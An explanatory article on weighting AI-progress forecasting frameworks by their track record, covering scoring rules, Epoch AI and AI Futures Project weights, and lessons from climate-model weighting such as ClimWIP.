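# Weighting AI forecasting methods by past performance when few forecasts have been tested

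## What does it mean to weight forecasting methods by their record?

Forecasts of AI progress estimate when AI systems will reach some level of capability, or how capable they will be by a given date. Governments, companies and researchers use them to plan safety rules, investment and research. A forecasting framework is a method for turning evidence into such forecasts. Several frameworks are in use, and their forecasts can differ by decades.

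*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, collected estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, defined as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The median date was 2047 in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, about 2033 on the forecasting website Metaculus in early 2026, and around 2050 in a widely cited 2020 model based on computing power. Later forecasts are no closer together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a report on a panel questioned in April and May, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI good enough to replace a company's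 entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

Some of this gap comes from definitions. Replacing AI researchers is a narrower milestone than matching professionals in every desk job, and Metaculus sets a lower bar for AGI than many other sources. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. But definitions do not explain the whole gap. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

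An official who has to decide how soon a regulation must be ready needs some way to combine these answers. The simplest is equal weighting, which gives every framework the same share whatever its record. The alternative is to give each framework a performance weight, which depends on how well it has forecast in the past. Some climate scientists weight their models this way, but people who combine AI forecasts today mostly set the weights by judgement. Sarma and colleagues are wary of any averaging and would rather have planners understand the view of technological change behind each forecast and prepare for several scenarios. That is reasonable advice, but a planner with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on each scenario, which is hard to do without weighting them somehow.

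### The four families of framework

Trend extrapolation extends a measured series into the future. A prominent example uses the time horizon, the evaluation organisation METR's measure of AI agents' progress. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators run each agent on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long a human expert would need for each one. They then fit a curve relating the length of a task to the agent's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially across successive models, and forecasters extrapolate by assuming that this growth will continue. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole series and about 131 days for the period since 2023. Over two years, the first implies 13-fold growth and the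 second 48-fold. Forecasters can check such extrapolations within months, as new models come out. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so forecasts of longer horizons can't be reliably checked with those tasks.

A compute anchor model estimates how much computing power a given AI capability needs and when that much will be affordable. The best known is researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model, whose inputs are described in a review of AI timelines by the research group Epoch AI. Cotra estimated the amount needed from reference points in nature, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime or the computation evolution performed to produce that brain. These range from about 10^24 to 10^52 operations. To estimate when that much will be affordable, the model projects algorithmic efficiency, hardware prices and developers'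 willingness to spend. Combining the two estimates gives a probability distribution over arrival dates. Nobody can score the final date until the capability arrives or a deadline passes, which may take decades, but the projections of price, efficiency and spending can be compared with data every year. A newer model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2027 forecast above, overlaps with trend extrapolation because it uses METR's time horizons to set the computing power that an automated coder would require.

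Expert surveys collect the judgements of people who work on AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers, the largest of its kind at the time. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, says in its *FAQ* that the team wrote to around 20,000 authors from six leading publication venues and about 15% responded. Most questions went to a random fraction of respondents. For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and aggregate the curves, so a survey's median date is already a combined forecast. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps call for judgement. AI Impacts advises readers to treat the numbers as rough estimates. The headline dates are decades away, although some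 surveys and panels also ask about the next year or two.

Forecasting platforms pool many people's probabilities. Metaculus aggregates them statistically, while Manifold runs a prediction market, in which users trade on outcomes and the price serves as the probability. Participants can draw on any source, including published trends, models and surveys, and can revise their forecasts whenever news arrives. The Metaculus median for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Many platform questions close within months, so platforms build up a record faster than surveys about distant milestones do. Markets are poorly suited to long-running questions, because traders must tie up their money until the answer is known.

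### Resolved questions

A framework's record consists of its forecasts on resolved questions, which are questions whose answers are now known. People can score these forecasts only if each question's wording settled in advance what would count as a yes.

Some of the expert panel's questions are much easier to settle than others. One is about the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model will have achieved by the end of 2026. METR publishes the measurements, so the answer should be clear soon after the year ends. The panel's AGI question needs a much more detailed definition. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The event counts as having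 happened when more than half of the panellists agree that such a system exists, even if nobody has tested one against the definition.

Another problem is that questions about arrival dates resolve only when the milestone is reached. In a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Formal validation could take several years, but AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, so the forecast already looks far too slow. A forecast that was far too fast about some other milestone may stay open for years, so scoring only the milestones that AI has already reached tends to favour frameworks that give early dates. The usual remedy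 is to ask about a deadline ("Will this happen by the end of 2027?"), because that question resolves whether or not the event happens.

Deadlines also make different kinds of output comparable. A compute anchor model produces a distribution over dates, from which a forecaster can read the probability for a particular year. A bare trend line gives no probability, so the forecaster has to add a margin of error first. One starting point is METR's estimate, based on an earlier set of tasks, that the doubling time for the whole series was between 162 and 223 days. That range covers only uncertainty about the past rate, so the forecaster still has to allow for the chance that the rate will change.

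### Scoring a forecast

Two scores are common. Let p be the probability a forecaster gave an event, and let x be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Brier score = (p − x)²

Log score = ln(p) if the event happened, and ln(1 − p) if it did not

A lower Brier score is better, and a perfect forecast has a score of 0. Log scores are never above 0, and scores closer to 0 are better.

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and another gives it 90%.

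| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Log score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | −0.36 | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | −0.11 | 0.81 | −2.30 |

A forecaster who says 90% scores better than one who says 70% by 0.08 on the Brier score if the event happens, and worse by 0.32 if it does not. Over many such events, saying 90% therefore gives a better average score only if more than 80% of them happen (about 81% on the log score). Both scores reward honest forecasts, in that a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% expects the best average score from saying 70%.

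A score on a single question is weak evidence of which method is better. If the true chance of an event is 70%, a forecast of 90% still has a seven in ten chance of outscoring the accurate forecast of 70%. Analysts therefore average scores over many questions. They also need to compare methods on the same questions, or at least equally hard ones, since it is easier to score well on next month's benchmark results than on events five years away.

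The log score penalizes extreme confidence in a wrong forecast much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecaster gives 99% to something that does not happen, the Brier score is 0.980 and the log score is −4.6. At 99.9%, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, while the log score falls to −6.9. At 100%, the log score is minus infinity. One confident mistake can therefore ruin a framework's average log score, whereas the Brier score for a single question never exceeds 1. The choice of score could decide which framework gets the larger weight, especially if one of them tends to produce narrow ranges.

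Two frameworks can also give very different long-term forecasts and still receive almost the same score. Epoch AI lists a median date of 2052 for transformative AI under the biological anchors model. The median is later than 2100 for "semi-informative priors", a model by Tom Davidson that starts from how long AI research has gone on without success. Yet the probabilities of transformative AI by 2030 are close, at 8% for biological anchors and 6% for Davidson's model. Their Brier scores will be 0.0064 and 0.0036 if it does not arrive by then, and about 0.85 and 0.88 if it does. The models differ much more on arrival by 2050, with probabilities of 47% and 11%, but no one can score those forecasts yet.

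### Combining the forecasts

Once each framework has a weight, there are two common ways to combine their probabilities. In both, the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1.

The weighted average of probabilities multiplies each probability by its weight and adds the results:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

The weighted geometric mean of odds first converts each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p). It then raises each set of odds to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and converts back into a probability:

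O = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × …, and P = O / (1 + O)

The two probabilities for 2050 are 47% and 11%. With equal weights, their average is 29%. The geometric mean of their odds (about 0.887 and 0.124) is about 0.331, which converts to a probability of 25%. If past scores justified giving the biological anchors model three-quarters of the weight, the average of probabilities would rise to 38% and the probability from the geometric mean of odds would rise to 35%.

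In this example the formulas differ by only a few percentage points. The gap grows when one of the probabilities is close to 0% or 100%. If Davidson's model gave 1% instead of 11%, with equal weights the average of probabilities would be 24%, while the geometric mean of odds would give under 9%. A forecast of exactly 0% with any positive weight would make the geometric result 0%.

Epoch AI used both formulas in its review, for different kinds of forecast. It averaged the probabilities from explicit models, because each model starts from its own assumptions. On this reading, a weight is the probability that a model's assumptions are right, and the average follows from the ordinary rules of probability. Strictly, that requires exactly one set of assumptions to be correct, but the models could all be wrong. For the judgements of people and platforms, which already take many considerations into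 account, Epoch AI used the geometric mean of odds. Better weights would not remove the disagreement caused by the choice of formula, which Epoch AI warned affected the combined dates from the explicit models even more than the weights did.

### What performance weighting needs

Performance weights can be expected to improve on equal weights only under three conditions.

Weighting methods by their record requires enough scored forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. The methods must also have given probabilities on comparable questions. For example, a survey of researchers about 2047 has little in common with a prediction market on next month's models.

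Weighting methods by their record makes sense only if the differences between their scores reflect skill. A framework that always produces early dates will score well when progress is fast, even if it reflects no insight into what drives progress, and the same is true of one that always produces late dates when progress is slow. This kind of luck can affect a whole batch of questions at once.

The skill must also last, because the weights would come mainly from questions that resolved within a year or two, while people want to use them for forecasts about much later dates. A framework that has predicted benchmark scores well would have to keep its advantage on different kinds of questions, and as the way AI research is done changes.

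## How are AI forecasting methods weighted today?

People chose the best-documented weights for AI forecasting methods by judging how each method works and whether its assumptions are plausible. Some also had a general impression of each method's past accuracy, but they did not calculate the weights from Brier or log scores.

### Epoch AI's weights from 2023

The figures in Epoch AI's January 2023 review of AI timelines are now mainly of historical interest, but Epoch AI was unusually open about how it arrived at them. The review covers ten forecasts of AGI or transformative AI, which is AI that would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Five came from explicit models. The other five were judgements by individuals or groups, and Epoch AI weighted these separately.

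Eight staff members supplied the weights. They estimated how likely it was that each model's assumptions and methodology were essentially accurate, and that the forecaster or group behind each judgement-based forecast was well calibrated on this problem. (If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.) Epoch AI then normalised each person's answers to add up to 1 and averaged them across the eight people.

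If a staff member gave three models probabilities of 40%, 20% and 20%, normalising would turn these into weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A much more sceptical colleague who answered 4%, 2% and 2% would get the same weights. Normalising therefore discards any doubts about the models as a group.

These are the weights for the five models, with the probability each one gave to transformative AI by 2050:

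| Model | What the forecast is based on | Probability by 2050 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Computing power needed, judged from brains and evolution | 47% | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | How long AI research has gone on without success | 11% | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | How often economies have shifted to much better ways of producing | 8% | 0.16 |
| Insights-based model | The rate of major AI discoveries since 1945 | 8% | 0.03 |
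| Whole brain emulation | When computers could simulate a human brain in detail | 25% | 0.03 |

Individual weights varied widely around the averages. One person gave biological anchors a weight of 0.14 and another gave it 0.83. According to Epoch AI, the main difference was how strongly people preferred "inside-view" models, which use detailed evidence about inputs such as computing power, to "outside-view" models, which rely on broad historical base rates. Transformative AI would be unprecedented, and there were no resolved questions about it that could have settled this disagreement.

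Past results influenced the weights informally. Whole brain emulation got a low weight partly because it has little to do with how companies are developing AI, and partly because its projections of computing power had not come true.

Past results also seem to have influenced the weights given to judgement-based forecasts. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters selected for strong results on Metaculus and in forecasting contests, got the largest weight, 0.40, and Metaculus got 0.23. Epoch AI said that most of its staff knew these two sources and had relatively high trust in their forecasting ability. But that trust was based largely on other kinds of questions, and Epoch AI noted that nobody knew how accurate Metaculus users were on long-term questions about AI.

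The remaining weights were 0.17 for a personal forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, 0.12 for one by the writer and grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, and 0.08 for a 2022 survey of 738 AI researchers, which therefore counted for less than either individual's forecast. Staff who gave biological anchors a high weight tended to do the same for Cotra's personal forecast, which she derived from an updated version of that model.

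### How much the weights change the answer

With Epoch AI's weights, the weighted average of the five probabilities for 2050 is:

0.50 × 47% + 0.28 × 11% + 0.16 × 8% + 0.03 × 8% + 0.03 × 25% ≈ 29%

Epoch AI published a figure of 27%. The small gap probably arises because it fitted a smooth curve to each forecast and combined the curves, which do not pass exactly through the numbers in the table. Other weights give very different answers:

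| Weights | Combined probability by 2050 |
|---|---|
| Everything on biological anchors | 47% |
| The staff member who favoured biological anchors most | 41% |
| Epoch AI's average weights | 29% |
| Equal weights | 20% |
| The staff member who favoured biological anchors least | 16% |

Two people at the same organisation would thus have reached 16% and 41% from the same five models. Weighting also changes the median date, which was 2089 with Epoch AI's weights and 2052 with biological anchors alone. With equal weights, the median would fall after 2100, because the probability by 2100 is only about 44%.

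The choice of weights affects the 2050 figure more than the choice of formula does, although Epoch AI warns that the formula matters even more than the weights. With Epoch AI's weights, the probability of transformative AI by 2050 is 29% using the average of probabilities and 24% using the geometric mean of odds. Switching to equal weights changes the 29% figure by more than that. The formula can matter more for dates in the far future, because several of the models assign a lot of probability to arrival centuries from now. In Epoch AI's weighted average, transformative AI does not become 90% likely until 3022.

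The weights matter much less for the judgement-based forecasts, whose probabilities for 2050 were all between 40% and 63%. Epoch AI's weights gave 57%, and equal weights would have given 53%.

### The AI Futures Project's three anchors

More recently, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) weighted three ways of setting one input to a single model. They describe this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which the AI Futures Project published in August. The model forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The input is the effective compute required for an Automated Coder, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

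The first version of the model based this estimate on METR's time horizon. The August version added two alternative anchors: coding uplift (how much AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies) and the revenue of the leading AI developer. Each author assigned weights to the three anchors, and the model combined the resulting forecasts in a weighted mixture.

A simplified version of the uplift method shows how such an anchor leads to a date. The method extrapolates uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means no speed-up. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that current uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

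The authors gave uplift the most weight because they thought it was clearer what level of uplift would correspond to an Automated Coder than what time horizon or revenue would. They also expected uplift minus 1 to follow a steadier exponential trend than the time horizon as effective compute grows. However, they said the time horizon is easier to measure than uplift and reflects coding ability more directly than revenue does. These reasons all concern measurement and fit, not whether one anchor had produced better forecasts than another.

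There is a good case for moving away from the time horizon. METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) pointed out that one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, which describes whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. It argued that the time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate that parameter precisely.

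Uplift is also hard to measure. An experiment by METR found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4, but the authors thought employees probably overestimate. With Kokotajlo's other two inputs unchanged, a current uplift of 1.2 would put the Automated Coder in about May 2029, and an uplift of 4 in about September 2027. This range is much narrower than 2028 to 2049, although it leaves out uncertainty about the doubling time.

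The three anchors gave similar dates in August, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three anchors feed into the same model and share its assumptions about future computing power and research. The authors also chose the inputs themselves, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Eli Lifland saw the output of the simplified uplift model before setting his uplift inputs.

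When all the anchors point to about the same date, changing their weights makes little difference. The final forecasts still differed. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The dates by which they were 90% confident it would arrive ranged from 2030 to 2070.

Part of the difference came from adjustments each author made by hand after running the model. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, partly because a similar adjustment to an earlier model now looked right to him. Kokotajlo moved his median one month earlier because of a comparison between real progress and *AI 2027*, a scenario that he and others published in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's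 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had described such comparisons as an additional forecasting method. Lifland and Kokotajlo both used past performance to adjust their forecasts rather than to set the anchors' weights.

### The November update

Less than three months later, the group revised its forecasts sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI's contribution. Lifland and colleagues interpreted this as a 1.7x speedup from AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

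The forecasters responded by filtering the model's many simulated trajectories, each of which uses different values for the uncertain inputs. They kept only the trajectories that matched the new estimate. The median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers then became February 2027. When they also required trajectories to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because this implied that the speed-up was growing more slowly.

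Filtering is a simple form of performance weighting inside one model, since it keeps trajectories that fit recent evidence and gives the rest a weight of zero. Here the filtering depended heavily on one evaluator's estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised if the true overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Filtering also cannot fix a model whose structure is wrong. The forecasters looked into why their model had missed the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion.

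The forecasters compared the filtered model with several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Each then settled on an overall view, again by judgement.

### RAND's finding

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues found no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers versus superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range geopolitical questions. AI researchers may lack forecasting skill, and superforecasters may lack knowledge of AI. The review synthesizes existing work and includes no new test. Language models drafted most of it, and researchers checked it. In a newer, informal comparison from October 2026, Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts had.

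Sarma and colleagues also rated several signals of AI progress by hand. They rated trends in computing power and investment as highly robust and predictions of specific dates low, partly because such predictions have no track record. These ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts when AGI will arrive.

The review says influential AI forecasting models deserve the same kind of scrutiny as climate models. Independent teams would reproduce the models, test how much the results depend on each assumption, build competing models with different structures, and compare predictions with outcomes as evidence comes in. Sarma and colleagues also recommend forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. They say weighting forecasters by their track record can substantially improve accuracy, but that extending this to long-range questions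 is an open problem.

### What judgement can use that scores cannot

Forecasters who weight methods by judgement can consider how each method works. Forecasts based on whole brain emulation could have a good record on computer hardware and still be a poor guide to AI, because companies are not trying to build AI by copying brains. A score also doesn't reflect a mistake that has yet to affect any resolved question. Until August, for example, the AI Futures Project's model ignored the time needed to retrain AI systems with new algorithms, which made very fast progress after the Automated Coder look too likely. The project could correct this without waiting for a forecast to fail.

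New methods have no scores, so a strict rule based on past performance could not have set a weight for coding uplift in August, however good the reasons for using that method. Judgement can take those reasons into account. It can also allow for overlap between forecasts, such as Cotra's model and her personal forecast, when too few questions have resolved to show whether the forecasts tend to have the same errors.

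The drawback is that people can favour methods whose answers they already believe. Someone who expects advanced AI soon may find the assumptions of a model with early dates more convincing, and without scores there is little to correct them. Choosing the weights before seeing the forecasts can partly prevent this, but it is hard to do with well-known forecasts like those in Epoch AI's review, because the people choosing the weights are likely to know them already.

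## How do climate scientists weight models by performance, and does it help?

Some climate scientists use a formula to weight climate models, and they can test whether the weights are likely to help. They need this test because dozens of models disagree about future warming, and nobody can check the projections for 2100 until then.

A climate model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. It divides the planet into grid cells and solves physics equations for each one. Modelling centres must approximate clouds and other processes smaller than a cell, and they choose different approximations. The centres run the same experiments and pool their results in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Its sixth phase, CMIP6, includes more than 60 named models (Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues, 2023, *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread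 (ClimSIPS v1.0.1)*).

Researchers have usually weighted all climate models equally, a practice known as "model democracy". Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) argued against strict model democracy in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, because some models match observations much better than others and many share components. When they tried a weighting scheme on Arctic sea ice, the weighted projections varied less and showed a faster decline than the unweighted ones. The scheme is now called ClimWIP, short for Climate model Weighting by Independence and Performance.

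### The formula

ClimWIP gives a model more weight if its simulation of the past resembles observations, and less weight if it closely resembles other models. This is the version used by Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*:

weight of model i ∝ exp(−(Dᵢ/σ_D)²) / (1 + Σ exp(−(Sᵢⱼ/σ_S)²))

The sum runs over every other model j. Dividing each result by the total makes the weights add up to 1.

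Dᵢ, the distance between model i and the observations, combines the model's errors on several measures into one number. The top of the fraction is 1 for a perfect match, 0.37 when D equals σ_D, and 0.02 when D is twice σ_D. A small σ_D therefore concentrates the weight on a few models, and a large one makes the performance part of the weights more equal, but changing σ_D doesn't change which model performs best.

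Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j. If model i resembles no other model, the denominator is about 1. If it has one exact copy, the denominator is about 2, so the two copies together get about the weight that one would get alone. The constant σ_S determines how similar two models must be to count as copies. Brunner and colleagues estimated it from repeated runs of the same model with slightly different starting conditions, which should count as copies.

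Here is an invented example with three models, using the paper's values of σ_D = 0.43 and σ_S = 0.54. Models A and B are near-copies (S = 0.15), and both are far from model C (S = 1).

| Model | D | Top of fraction | Bottom of fraction | Weight | Projected warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.61 | 1.96 | 0.36 | 3 °C |
| B | 0.3 | 0.61 | 1.96 | 0.36 | 3 °C |
| C | 0.5 | 0.26 | 1.06 | 0.28 | 5 °C |

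With equal weights, the average warming is 3.7 °C. Weighting by performance alone cuts C's share to 17% and the average to 3.3 °C. Adding the independence term raises C's share to 28% and the average to 3.6 °C, because A and B each add little information beyond the other.

The result depends heavily on σ_D. Halving it would reduce C's share to about 3%, and doubling it would raise the share to 43%. Different choices of σ_D could move the average anywhere from 3 °C to almost 4 °C, so the scheme needs a principled way to set it.

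### The perfect-model test

One option would be to choose the σ_D that fits past observations best. But a model can match the past well without being a better guide to the future, for example if the measures of performance have little to do with future warming. Brunner and colleagues instead set σ_D with a perfect-model test, which treats one model's output as the truth:

1. Remove one model from the set and pretend that its simulated past and future are what really happens.
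2. Compare the remaining models with its simulated past, and use the results to calculate their weights.
3. Combine the remaining models' projections with these weights, and check whether the removed model's future warming falls between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the combined forecast.
4. Repeat this with each model in turn as the truth.

A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile should contain the truth 80% of the time. If it contains the truth only 60% of the time, the weighting is too strong and the combined forecast is overconfident. The researchers choose the strongest weighting (the smallest σ_D) for which the range still contains the truth 80% of the time. Choosing the weights whose average best matches the stand-in truths often produces ranges that are too narrow.

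The test can also fail to find a suitable σ_D. According to the documentation for ESMValTool's *Climate model Weighting by Independence and Performance (ClimWIP)*, a software version of the scheme, this is likely because there are too few models (it recommends more than 20) or because the performance measures are not relevant to the quantity being forecast.

A perfect-model test only measures how well weighting would work if the real climate behaved like one of the models. If every model leaves out the same important process, the stand-in truths leave it out too, so the test cannot reveal the problem.

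### What weighting did to the warming projections

Brunner and colleagues weighted 33 CMIP6 models, using 129 simulation runs. They compared the models with observations from 1980 to 2014 on five measures: the geographical patterns of temperature and sea-level air pressure, the year-to-year variability of each, and the temperature trend. For the observations, they averaged two reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather that combine measurements with a weather model.

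The temperature trend was the measure most closely related to future warming, but it was also the noisiest. Runs of a single model that differed only in their starting conditions could have trends as far apart as those of different models, so a model could match the observed trend by luck. The researchers tried several mixtures and settled on giving the trend half of the performance score and the other four measures an eighth each. This gave good average results in the perfect-model test and limited the damage in the worst cases.

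The researchers then ran a second perfect-model test, using 27 models from the previous phase, CMIP5, as the truth. These models had played no part in setting σ_D, and the researchers left out their closest CMIP6 relatives. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to a range of possible values. Weighting improved the median score by about 12% to 22%, depending on the emissions scenario and the period. In about 15% of cases, it made the forecast worse, by up to about 25%.

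For late-century warming under high emissions, weighting did worst when the model MIROC-ESM stood in for the real climate. The models that better matched its simulated past projected less warming, so the weights lowered the forecast. But MIROC-ESM went on to warm more than the unweighted average. The same could happen with the real climate, and scientists would not be able to tell at the time.

When Brunner and colleagues calculated weights from real observations, projected warming fell. These figures are for 2081–2100, compared with 1995–2014:

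| Scenario | Average, unweighted | Average, weighted | Weighted 66% range | Change in width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High emissions | 4.1 °C | 3.7 °C | 3.1–4.6 °C | 13% narrower |
| Low emissions | about 1.1 °C | 1.0 °C | 0.7–1.4 °C | 24% narrower |

Most of the change was at the upper end, because several of the models that projected the most warming matched the past poorly. The best-performing model received a weight of 0.13, about four times an equal share but not enough to dominate the result. The three worst received less than a twentieth of an equal share, which nearly excluded them.

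### When weighting does more harm than good

In *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections*, Weigel, Knutti and colleagues (2010) drew on seasonal forecasting to warn against careless weighting. Andreas Weigel summarised the warning in a 2011 workshop paper, *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, where he said that inappropriate weights can lose more accuracy than the best possible weights would gain. Reto Knutti was also the first author of the 2017 paper that argued for weighting.

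Suppose two models make independent errors that average zero. The better model's expected squared error is 1, and the worse model's is 2.

| Weight on better model | Weight on worse model | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| 2/3 (the best choice) | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.00 |

The best weights reduce the error by 0.08 compared with equal weights. Swapping those weights between the two models increases it by 0.25, three times as much. The ratio is the same whatever the size of the two models' errors, as long as they differ. These weights therefore beat equal weighting only if the better model is identified more than three-quarters of the time. Equal weighting is also hard to beat because it already outperforms the better model used alone.

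Weigel and his colleagues found a similar pattern in two real systems that forecast temperatures a few months ahead. They used about 40 years of hindcasts, which are forecasts of past periods made with only the data available beforehand. Weighting the two systems equally beat using either alone, and weights based on all 40 years did better still. With less than 20 years of hindcasts, the estimated weights were so unreliable that equal weights worked better.

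Projections for the end of the century have no such set of past forecasts. Weigel added that scientists have already used observations to calibrate climate models, so a good match with those observations is weaker evidence than it appears. Some processes that matter little today, such as feedbacks between warming and the carbon cycle, could also become important later. He concluded that equal weighting may be safer for many purposes unless what scientists can observe is clearly related to what they want to predict.

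ClimWIP partly addresses this objection. The perfect-model test limits how strong the weights can be and estimates how often they will do harm. For global temperature, the observations are also plausibly linked to the forecast, since a model that has warmed too fast in response to greenhouse gases will probably continue to do so. The problem of calibration remains. Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2010), in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, also warned that scientists may be using the same data to develop, evaluate and weight models.

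Weighting every model equally also has a problem, because centres that submit several versions of their model get more influence. Merrifield and colleagues grouped closely related CMIP6 models into families and gave each family equal weight. Compared with counting every run equally, this lowered the median climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, by 0.43 °C. Their weighting did not use the models' performance, so some of the excess warming in the unweighted set came from counting similar models repeatedly.

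Correcting for similarity can also penalize models for improving. As models improve, they should agree more with one another, and a poorly designed scheme would reduce their weights as if they were copies. Newer versions of ClimWIP therefore use different sets of measures for performance and similarity.

### Do the best models stay the best?

Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, tested whether models that performed well in one period also did so in the next. They compared 17 models with observed temperatures from the 20th century. They picked the models with the smallest errors over a 20-year period, such as 1900–1919, and tested them on the following 20 years. They repeated this for every possible starting year and for groups of one to 16 models.

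For global temperature, the groups with good records had larger errors on average than randomly chosen groups of the same size. No group clearly beat the average of all 17 models. In Siberia, groups of two to five selected models did slightly better on average than the full set, but outperformed it in only 62% of the test periods.

On average, 62% of the eight best models in one 20-year period dropped out of the top eight in the next. If the rankings had been random, about 53% would have dropped out, because nine of the 17 places are outside the top eight. A good rank in one period therefore didn't help predict a good rank in the next.

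Reifen and Toumi suggested that different processes dominate at different times. A model that handles sea ice well might do best in one period, and one that handles El Niño well in another. Natural fluctuations could also have changed the rankings, because a model may match a 20-year period by chance.

Reifen and Toumi's result is weaker evidence against ClimWIP than it first appears. They ranked models by how well each matched average temperatures over short periods, when global warming was small. By the end of this century, differences in how the models respond to greenhouse gases should matter much more than natural fluctuations. ClimWIP also uses several measures, so one lucky match is less likely to earn a model a large weight. But the evidence that this is enough comes mostly from tests that use other models in place of the real climate. Reifen and Toumi used real observations, though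 these can't settle whether it is enough for projections of 2100.

More recent work has not produced a consensus. *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues, 2026) is a review that found most studies still use equal weights. Several studies reported that carefully chosen subsets of models had smaller errors than the full set, by roughly 10% to 20% for air temperature and 12% for rain and snow. But the review also cites evidence that a model's past performance correlates only weakly with how much future change it projects. It notes that weighting can penalise unusual models that contain useful information, and describes a proposal to remove only severely unrealistic models.

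Moderate weighting seems to help with projections of global temperature, where the link between past and future is fairly strong. The case for weighting is weaker for other quantities, and researchers have to make it separately for each.

### Models that run too hot

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, faced this problem in its sixth assessment. Some CMIP6 models had a climate sensitivity above 5 °C, higher than in earlier generations of models. Over the roughly 55 years from 1970, the average CMIP6 model warmed around 25% faster than the real world, according to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*.

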